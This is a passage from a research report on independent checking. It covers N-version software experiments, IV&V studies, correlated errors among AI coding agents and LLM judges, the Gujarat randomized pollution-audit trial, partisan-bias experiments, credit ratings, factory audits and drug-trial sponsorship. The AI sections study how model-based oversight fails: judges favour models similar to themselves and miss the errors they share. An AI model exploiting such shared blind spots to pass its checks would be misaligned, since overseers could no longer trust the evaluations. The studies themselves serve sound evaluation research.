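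The argument over the specification is harder to settle. Avizienis thought that Knight and Leveson's six-page specification and few hundred lines of code left teams little room to differ, whereas UCLA's specification ran to 64 pages and its programs to at least 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson replied that the 64 pages prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the teams little to design differently, and UCLA's own report described part of the document as overspecified. Both sides identified a real problem. A specification that settles every detail passes its mistakes to every team, just as the Shuttle's backup flight program inherited the primary one's algorithms. A loose specification lets teams produce different designs, but they may still misread it in the same way.

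A larger experiment mostly settled the central question. NASA led a team from four universities that produced 20 programs, using a development method close to UCLA's, and ran them on 921,000 inputs. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991), which Knight and Kelly both co-authored, reported that these programs did not fail independently either. Voting among three versions lowered the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%, so the defenders were right that separate teams bring a large improvement. They were wrong to assume that a better process would make the failures independent.

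In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently at the low rates required of the most critical systems, and that the arguments for assuming independence without such evidence are too weak. US aviation rules, for example, require failures of critical systems on airliners to be "extremely improbable", which in practice means at most one in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, which had paid for part of the 1986 experiment.

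### Development with and without an IV&V team

Experiments in which programmers write the same program give only indirect evidence about checkers. *Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation* (Arthur, Gröner and colleagues, 1999) reports a more direct test, also funded by NASA Langley. Two groups developed software from the same requirements, and only one of them had an IV&V team. In each phase of development, the researchers recorded which faults each group detected and how long the group took to remove them.

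*Reducing the Mean Time to Remove Faults Through Early Fault Detection* (1996), the first report on the experiment, found that the group with the IV&V team detected its errors earlier and removed them faster. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998) reported that this group's finished system was also substantially more robust in a test of whether it operated correctly. In *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, Arthur and Nance (2000) reported that the group found errors a full phase earlier and spent about half as much effort removing them. Its documentation was also better, and its development process varied less. They credited part of this to the IV&V team's scrutiny of the requirements and design documents, where it caught ambiguous statements before anyone had built on them.

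This is the right kind of experiment, but it compared only one group with IV&V and one without, so a difference in the groups' ability would look exactly like an effect of IV&V. The researchers reported statistical significance, but a test on many faults from two groups can show only that the groups differed, not why. The design does not separate the effect of independence from that of extra labour, because a group with an additional team of checkers would probably find faults sooner even if the checkers reported to the development manager. The experiment also did not vary who controlled the checkers' budget.

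By contrast, *A practical experience with independent verification and validation* reports that IV&V helped neither the development process nor the product on real projects. The Software Engineering Laboratory, which studied flight software at NASA, used IV&V on two medium-sized flight dynamics projects and compared them with two similar past projects on productivity, reliability and ease of maintenance. This evidence is no stronger, since two past projects are a poor control group, but it is a reason to doubt that the benefit is as dependable as Arthur and Nance suggested when they called V&V without independence "a recipe for failure".

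Arthur and Nance also defended the cost of IV&V. They cited a 1981 study by Radatz, which estimated that IV&V recovers 92% to 180% of its cost when it begins with the requirements, but only 20% to 28% when it begins with coding. The difference makes sense if IV&V saves money mainly by catching mistakes before developers build on them. They also cited the large share of software projects that run late or over budget, but this is weaker evidence because the figures do not compare projects with and without IV&V.

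### The 1986 experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI in place of the 27 student programmers. They used the original specification, the same 200-case acceptance test and a million random inputs. They combined 23 models with five coding tools, which let a model edit files and run code, and asked each combination to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test.

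More than half of these programs (27) never failed. The others often failed on the same inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have been expected to fail on 115 inputs, but they did so on 429. Most of the overlap came from two of the 15 conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle sometimes contains them. Programs written by several companies' models and in all three languages made this mistake.

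Using a different coding tool or language made little difference to how often two programs failed on the same inputs. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of those from the same tool failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those from different tools and 55% of those in different languages.

Ron and colleagues were still enthusiastic about voting, because the average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for three. Much of that gain came from outvoting a single bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average program would have failed about 173 times. Voting is good at removing an outlier like this but much less useful against a mistake that most of the programs share.

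Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a broader study, with twelve models, 224 contest problems and five programming languages. They calculated how much reliability voting would add if failures were independent, and what share of that gain voting achieved. This let them compare groups of programs that had something in common with groups that did not.

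| What the five voting programs share or vary | Share of the possible gain when it is the same | Share of the possible gain when it varies |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 42% | 44% |

Using a second model helped much more than using a second language. Giving the same model new instructions, such as asking it to think "out of the box", helped very little. Even with different models, voting achieved less than half of the possible gain. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for five.

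Programs that failed on different inputs could also share a fault. One problem was to work out which cells of a grid were connected. Thirty-four faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most of them came from the same reasoning error of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring its layout. Counting the patterns would make these programs seem much more diverse than they were.

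No pair of models did better than the best single model, which reached 0.98, compared with 0.97 for the best pair. Some pairs were well matched, such as OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the least overlap and achieved 69% of the possible gain with five programs. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models, partly because of cost, so the exact figures may not hold for stronger ones.

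### Models that judge other models

Developers often have one AI model grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. They may choose a grader from a different company so that no model grades its own answers. This protects against shared blind spots only if the two companies' models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They used two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. On the smaller leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the larger one, they agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance.

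Models from the same company agreed more, but only by 2.2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 6.6 on the other, after allowing for other characteristics such as accuracy. Accuracy mattered more on the smaller leaderboard, where agreement was about 5.5 points higher for a model one standard deviation more accurate than average. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the companies had announced no connection between them. Comparing the two models' answers would therefore have exposed almost none of the errors they shared.

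The overlap distorts grading because a judge that works from its own knowledge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, and rejects a right answer to a question it would have got wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much a judge's bias depends on its similarity to the model it judges. Their measure, CAPA, compares two models' agreement with what chance would produce given their accuracy:

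similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of ten-option questions correctly. Independent models would choose the same answer 81.1% of the time, nearly always because both were right. If these two agree on 90% of questions, their similarity is (0.9 − 0.811) / (1 − 0.811), or about 0.47. Independent models score 0 and identical ones 1. (The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so that a near-tie does not count as a firm choice.)

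Nine judges then graded 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. The more similar a model was to its judge, the higher its score, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because a more accurate model will tend to agree with a good judge. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, judged that a small Qwen model was right 71% of the time and that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was right 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice test with an answer key, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. The same bias could affect evaluators who delegate analysis to AI agents.

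Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. They noted that they had shown correlation, not causation. Proving causation would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it worse, and nobody knows how to do this.

Programming tests by Nogueira and colleagues provide some evidence against this trend. The stronger models had the more distinctive failures because they avoided simple errors that the weaker ones shared. The studies measured different things, so both results may be right. When two strong models are marked wrong on a multiple-choice question, the question probably contains a tempting wrong option or the answer key is wrong. A program can be wrong in many more ways than an answer to a question with four options.

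Tests on other tasks in 2026 mostly confirmed that models' errors overlap heavily.

- **Forecasting.** In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters the usual range is 0.1 to 0.3.
- **Law.** In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%.
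- **Estimation.** In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), two answers from one small model had errors with a correlation of 0.91, and answers from two different models 0.59. At 0.59, thirty different models are worth about 1.65 independent ones.

Removing the 5.5% of questions with doubtful answer keys made little difference to the overlap in the estimation test, so faulty keys do not explain it. The human comparison in the forecasting test is less reliable because it comes from earlier research on other questions.

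### Choosing a second checker

A model's family is a poor guide to whether its mistakes will differ from another model's. In the estimation test, models of the same family were no more alike than models of different families. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) used an auditor from Google's Gemma family to check the work of Qwen models, and its errors overlapped with theirs no less than a Qwen auditor's would have. Measured overlap was a better guide. Replacing a single judge with a two-stage panel brought a gain of 10 points for the panel whose errors overlapped least with the judge's, and 3 points for the panel whose errors overlapped most. The comparison covered only six panels, so the pattern may not hold generally.

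A less accurate checker can still be worth having if it makes different errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes a question that a mixed group of models with an average accuracy of 72% answered correctly. A group with an average of 81% got it wrong because nearly all its GPT models made the same error. This is a single example that illustrates the paper's method, and the Colombian vote shows that adding weaker models to a strong one can easily make the result worse.

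Using a separate author, whether a person or a model, helps, but less than a calculation that assumes independence would suggest. A different person catches most of the first person's slips but often shares the misconceptions that the problem invites. Using a different programming language helps a little. Using a different model helps much more than running the same one twice, but choosing one from a different company adds little benefit that anyone can count on in advance. The customer can measure how independent two checkers are by giving both the same system with known faults and counting the faults that both miss. The result depends on which faults are used, and easy slips planted for the test would make almost any pair of checkers look more independent than they are.

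## Experiments on who pays and whose side the checker is on

The experiments on separate programs and models did not vary who paid the checkers or whom they worked for. The strongest evidence on those questions comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Economists and the state regulator changed how plants got their auditors, then had other engineers repeat the auditors' measurements. Psychologists have also tested in the laboratory whether people working for one side can still judge fairly when they try.

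### How plants in Gujarat bought their audits

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat went to court over the state's failure to stop factories dumping waste into an irrigation canal. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), by 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, describes the case. The Gujarat High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit an outside audit every year. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

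As safeguards, the scheme required auditors to renew their certificates every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed their certificates to be withdrawn for filing false reports. But each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800. Plants paid an average of about $480, and both auditors and plants said that a report could be bought for $200 to $300. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the samples.

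Auditors in Gujarat had another reason to misreport besides the future fees in DeAngelo's model. An auditor who had already agreed on the result could save the cost of measuring. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review.

### What the trial changed

The trial covered all 473 plants subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of them to a new arrangement for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

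| Change | How it worked | What it altered |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Researchers drew the auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept it | Managerial: the plant no longer chose its checker |
| Central pool | The study's funds paid every auditor a flat fee of about $900 | Financial: the plant no longer controlled the fee |
| Re-checks | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days later | Supervision of the auditors |
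| Accuracy bonus (second year only) | Fees ranged from about $700 to $1,050, depending on how well an auditor's readings matched the re-checks | Reward for accuracy |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of the plants that had hired their own auditors, who did not know this might happen. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with a second measurement under both arrangements.

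### What happened to the readings and to the pollution

Under the usual arrangement, the audits of particulates (soot and dust in chimney gases) were nearly useless. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, and 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. The re-checks found that 59% of plants were over the limit and only 19% were in that band. Plants aiming to finish just under the limit can't explain the auditors' cluster of readings, because the re-checks would then have shown it too.

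The pattern held across all eight air and water pollutants in the comparison.

| | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant hired its auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New arrangement | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. Auditors who worked for the plants also understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, and the new arrangement reduced that understatement by about 70%.

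Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new arrangement. This is the trial's most informative result, because it makes it unlikely that the reform merely attracted more honest firms. When the researchers compared readings with the re-checks, the difference between a firm's work under the two arrangements was in the same direction but too imprecise to rule out chance.

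About six months after the last audit visits, a survey measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new arrangement emitted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

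The average reduction depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction fell by almost half, to 0.11 standard deviations. They argued that the extreme readings were genuine because the same plants had records of earlier violations.

The number of plants within the limit barely changed, because the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator's records suggest that more honest reporting reduced pollution only where the regulator was likely to act on the report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases when it was above ten times the limit.

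Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but described these figures as far from definitive. They also warned that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the engineers who did the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### Which change did the work

The trial introduced the changes as a package because the sample was too small to test them one at a time. It is therefore good evidence that financial and managerial separation work when combined with supervision and a fee that covers the cost of the audit, but it does not show the effect of either separation alone.

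Duflo and colleagues expected each part to be weak without the others. An auditor who is paid more but not supervised can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. Re-checks do little if plants can still hire lenient auditors. And an auditor the plant did not choose will still skip the sampling if the fee does not cover its cost.

Two findings hint that supervision and rewards made a large contribution. First, reported readings under the new arrangement jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. The researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so something else that changed at that time could explain the jump. Second, firms that had recently had a reading re-checked became more accurate at the plants that still hired them directly, probably because they realised that re-checks might happen there too. Those firms still depended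 on the plants for their fees, so some of the apparent effect of independence may come from the re-checks.

In 2015 Gujarat adopted fixed fees and random assignment of auditors, which software now carries out. As of 2019 it had not adopted on-site re-checks, according to 3ie, and officials were reviewing the audit reports instead. The state thus has a version of the two separations without the supervision, a combination that the trial did not test. By the researchers' reasoning it should work less well, because a plant can bribe the assigned auditor with less risk that anyone will notice a false reading.

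India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the country still needs pooled fees, so that the audited company does not pay its auditor directly.

### Judging value for one side

An auditor who reports a reading without taking a sample presumably knows that the report is false, but most conflicts of interest are less blatant. Records of real cases don't reliably show how such conflicts affect an honest person's judgement. If experts hired by the defence tend to favour the defence, working for that side may have influenced them, or the lawyers may have picked experts who already leaned that way. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*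 makes this point about field studies of expert witnesses. An experiment can separate the two explanations by assigning people to sides at random.

In an influential early experiment, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues found that people were less likely to settle a legal dispute when they knew which side they were on. In their explanation, people who know their role read the facts of the case in their own favour. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results.

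Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested people in a job closer to a checker's. In their second and third experiments, volunteers worked in groups of four as a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same report on a company that was for sale. The agents advised their clients, and the buyer and seller then negotiated a price. The experimenters also asked each agent to estimate the company's true value as impartially as possible, and the client never saw this estimate. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of that.

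| Average private estimate | Buyer's agents | Seller's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment | $9.8 million | $17.6 million |
| Third experiment | $11.3 million | $16.5 million |

The reward for accuracy did not remove the bias, and the agents greatly underestimated its size. In the second experiment, the seller's agents thought their role had raised their estimates by $0.9 million, and the buyer's agents thought theirs had lowered them by $0.1 million. These effects add up to about $1 million, but the actual gap was nearly $8 million. In the third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and 25% were right.

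Moore and colleagues also varied how the agents earned their money. Some received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped the client would reward them with further business. Only 17% of those hoping for further business endorsed the client's valuation unchanged, compared with about half of the others, and the changes they suggested were usually towards a more extreme figure. But the type of payment had no significant effect on the agents' private estimates, which were biased even among agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing from their client's success.

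If this holds for safety checkers, an outside budget will not be enough while the checkers still see themselves as working for the developer. They would also need managerial separation. The experiment is weak evidence that money makes no difference, because it had only 56 agents in six groups and could easily have missed a moderate effect. The third experiment found no significant difference between agents who never met their clients, agents who sat beside them, and agents who spent a few minutes getting to know them, but it had the same weakness.

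### Whether professionals do better

The first of the three experiments used 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that they were the company's external auditor, and half that an outside investor had hired them. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second 21%. The first group's own valuations were also more favourable to the company, but the difference was not statistically significant.

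An eight-point difference is much smaller than the gap between the buyer's and seller's agents, but the manipulation was only a few words on a questionnaire. The auditors also had reasons to be on their guard, since the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. Because the cases had no clear answers, the experiment cannot show which group was closer to the truth.

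Some auditors worked out their own figures before seeing the company's, and the others saw the company's figures first. The order made no significant difference. Leveson's committee wanted checkers to form their own understanding of a system, and this result suggests that doing so may not protect them from bias towards the client.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) ran a more realistic test in forensic psychology. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, they paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders on two standard tests of the risk of reoffending. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the experts attended a two-day training workshop. Weeks later they met a real attorney and scored four case files, believing that a state agency needed the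 work. The researchers misled some into thinking they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations, though not every expert showed the bias. It was stronger on a test of psychopathic traits, which leaves more room for judgement, than on a more standardised test based on statistics about past offenders. By analogy, safety checkers may be more vulnerable to similar bias in validation than in verification against a precise specification.

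Later experiments gave mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany, supposedly hired by the defence, the child's lawyer or the court, to assess whether a child's allegation of abuse was credible. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups. But in judging which evidence was most important, the defence's experts put more weight on evidence against the allegation than those working for the child's lawyer, a difference that only just reached significance.

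Half of the participants used a structured method from intelligence analysis, scoring each piece of evidence against every explanation in a table. The method made no significant difference to their ratings or to the evidence they chose. Otzipka and Volbert also reviewed two earlier sets of experiments that used the same materials. The bias appeared in one set, where asking people to consider both sides did not help, but not in the other. The hiring letters from the defence and the child's lawyer each stressed only one side of the case, so some of the bias in experiments like these may come from one-sided information rather than loyalty.

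### Why honesty and disclosure may not be enough

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, called the process "moral seduction", because professionals often do not realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If they are right, codes of ethics that require checkers to ignore the client's interests and heavier penalties both rely on checkers correcting an error they cannot see.

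Disclosing a conflict of interest leaves the reader of the report to judge how much it biased the checker. The agents in the laboratory could not judge the size of their own bias, and a reader who knows only that a conflict exists has even less to go on. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest*, a research summary, adds that disclosure can sometimes make matters worse, because advisers who have admitted a conflict may feel freer to give biased advice. The remaining option is to use a checker who does not work for the side that wants a particular answer.

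The laboratory studies can't show that this is the only remedy. Unlike auditors or safety checkers, their agents had an explicitly partisan job, and they held it for about an hour. Every group of agents could earn a $3 reward for accuracy, so the experiments can't show whether the reward reduced the bias. Nobody faced a lawsuit or a lost licence for a dishonest report.

Moore and colleagues acknowledged that the lack of penalties was perhaps the most serious limit on their results. They argued that penalties for professionals are distant and uncertain, whereas the wish to please a client is immediate. The Gujarat trial fits this argument quite well, since its auditors knew that a re-check could follow any visit within days, and their reports became much more accurate. Frequent, prompt financial incentives may therefore reduce bias even if the remote threat of prosecution does not.

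### Carrying the results to engineering and AI

Most auditors in the Gujarat trial could have measured the pollution correctly but had reasons not to. The trial is therefore evidence about whether checkers examine a system and report what they find, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they can find a difficult fault. Auditing there was also unusually bad before the reform. A similar reform would have less to correct where auditors already do most of the checks, so the 80% fall in false reports is a poor guide to what would happen at a competent engineering firm.

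Re-checks worked in Gujarat partly because a second team could measure the same waste water with the same equipment. Similarly, an evaluator can rerun a test of an AI system, and an engineer can recalculate a load. But much of safety assurance consists of judgements, such as whether anyone has overlooked a hazard. A second measurement can't settle these, so there is no standard of accuracy on which to base a bonus.

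Random assignment also depends on having plenty of interchangeable auditors. In the trial, more auditors volunteered than could be used, and a visit took about a day. Duflo and colleagues noted that assignments may need to last longer than a year in complex settings, where an auditor must first learn the client's affairs. They also thought that reputation might keep auditors more honest in markets with only a few large firms, but recent US experience made them doubt that reputation was enough without a regulator.

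Researchers have still taken up these ideas for AI. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours having a regulator choose the auditor or a central fund pay the fee. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that payment not depend on the results. It also notes that few people have the technical expertise, so excluding every expert with a conflict of interest could leave too few qualified auditors. The paper would therefore allow exceptions to the usual safeguards if auditors justify them and disclose them prominently. The laboratory results are a reason to be cautious about relying on that disclosure.

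## Records of audits, ratings and trials, compared by who paid

Auditors, rating agencies and drug researchers leave thousands of records of their ordinary work. Researchers can sort these records by who paid and measure how far the results differ, over many more cases than an experiment could cover. It is harder to tell why they differ because, unlike in trials such as the one in Gujarat, nobody assigned the payers at random. The cause may be *selection*, as when lawyers pick friendly experts. For example, companies with good products may be more willing to pay for an assessment. The better studies reduce this problem by comparing two assessments of the same thing.

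### Bond ratings before and after 1974

A bond is a loan that investors make to a company, and a rating agency grades how likely the company is to repay it. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. Both agencies rated the same bonds during those four years.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it tended to rate the same bond higher than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category. According to Jiang and colleagues, this lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

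Comparing S&P with Moody's rules out changes in the bond market as the cause, because these would have affected both agencies. The comparison does not rule out some other change within S&P in 1974. But S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, whereas a general loosening of standards would have raised the others too.

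The study compared ratings with other ratings, so it can't show that S&P's new ratings were less accurate than its old ones, which may have been too harsh. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) came closer to testing accuracy, but it examined how long a company had been with an agency, not who paid. Companies that had been with an agency for longer had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often. Investors also demanded a discount on these companies' bonds, so some had apparently noticed that the better ratings did not mean a lower risk of default.

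Charging investors doesn't guarantee neutral ratings. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulators make some investors hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so those investors want generous ratings on high-yield bonds. Changing who pays a checker makes it more independent only if the new payer has no stake in the result.

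### Factory audits and returning auditors

Brands that buy clothes, toys and electronics from factories abroad use outside auditors to check working conditions. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, a few weeks after auditors certified a factory in Karachi, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses records of 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The records came from one of the world's largest factory-auditing firms, which asked to remain anonymous. Its auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit of rules on child labour, working hours, wages, fire safety and similar matters.

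Every factory in the sample had at least two audits, so Short and colleagues could compare audits of the same factory. This removes the effect of factory traits that don't change, such as industry or country. They also adjusted for the number of earlier audits because factories tend to fix what an audit exposes. A fourth audit typically found 2.8 fewer violations than the first.

| Difference between audits | Change in violations recorded |
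|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer (8%) |
| The team included someone who had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer (4%) |
| The best-trained member had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | 0.35 more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all men | Nearly 0.5 more |

The effect of payment looks small beside the one in Gujarat, where auditors working for the plants overstated compliance by 29 percentage points. One likely reason is that brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A factory that paid therefore had less power over its auditor than a plant in Gujarat, which also chose its auditor. The comparison is loose because nobody re-checked the factories, and the audits may have missed many violations whoever paid for them.

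The second row of the table concerns a personal tie. A returning auditor may have grown friendly with the managers, or may look in the same places as last time and miss the same problems. The data can't separate these explanations. Managers at several auditing firms said that sending the same people could make an audit faster and cheaper, and few worried about the practice. Short and colleagues recommended rotating auditors.

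Seven more training courses for the audit team were also associated with one more recorded violation, a larger difference than the one linked to payment. A brand that pays for an audit but accepts a poorly trained team may therefore get a worse audit than if the factory had paid for a better-trained team.

Selection bias is less of a worry here than in most such records. The firm assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, and interviews suggested that brands did not base the choice of who paid on a factory's record. Short and colleagues still could not rule out unmeasured differences between the audits, and called for randomised experiments.

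### Drug trials and the sponsor's product

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on whether results differ by who paid. Pharmaceutical companies pay for many of the trials of their own drugs, and researchers have compared these with other trials since the 1990s. Cochrane, a network of researchers who review medical evidence, combined 75 papers that made such comparisons for drugs and medical devices in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, last updated in 2017. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

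Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the sponsor's product worked (margin of error 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of industry-sponsored studies would. Industry-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to have favourable overall conclusions, and their conclusions matched their results less often.

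Cochrane's reviewers also checked for weak methods and found little difference between the industry's studies and the others. The industry's studies were better at *blinding*, or keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. An outsider who judged each study by a standard checklist would therefore have missed the bias.

These figures can't show how much of the difference comes from payment, since companies may pay for trials of drugs they expect to succeed. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that, among influential trials with some industry money, 92% of those funded by industry alone favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. The same doubt applies here, since companies may be more willing to pay the whole cost of a trial when they are confident of the result.

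Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, removed much of this selection by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs with different funders. For example, the drug company Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in the 1990s and later paid for trials against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded and in one of the three with other funding.

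In Oostrom's main sample of 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its manufacturer was a sponsor. Companies tested better drugs and chose weaker competitors, but the 49% figure already accounts for both.

Most of the sponsorship effect seems to have come from choices about which trials to publish. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair of drugs had similar doses, lengths and patients, but sponsored trials were much more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well. Oostrom's collection had results for only 23% of the 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. Oostrom roughly estimated that including all the missing trials would shrink the effect by 50% to 90%, depending on how many there were. This assumes the missing trials resemble the 77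 unpublished ones in the collection.

A sponsor that controls which results are published can bias the record even if no researcher misreports a result. Outside funding would help, and so would ending the sponsor's control over publication. In 2005 leading medical journals began to refuse trials that had not been registered before enrolling patients. The link between sponsorship and favorable results was weaker afterwards, but other rules and practices changed in the same years, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

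Industry funding does not always go with larger effects. In animal research on statins, which lower cholesterol, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reported smaller measured effects in the industry-sponsored studies. Those studies were still more likely to reach a favourable conclusion (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28). University researchers may also want striking results because these help them publish.

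### Enron, Andersen and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

In the 1990s, financial audit firms also sold more and more consulting, tax advice and computer systems to the companies they audited. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* reports that these services grew 26% a year between 1993 and 1999, compared with 9% for audits.

Enron, a Houston energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that its accounts had overstated its profits and left out debts. Arthur Andersen had approved those accounts. *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality*, a statistical review of research on such fees, reports that Enron paid Andersen roughly $26 million for the audit and roughly the same for other services. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned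 the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost nearly all its clients.

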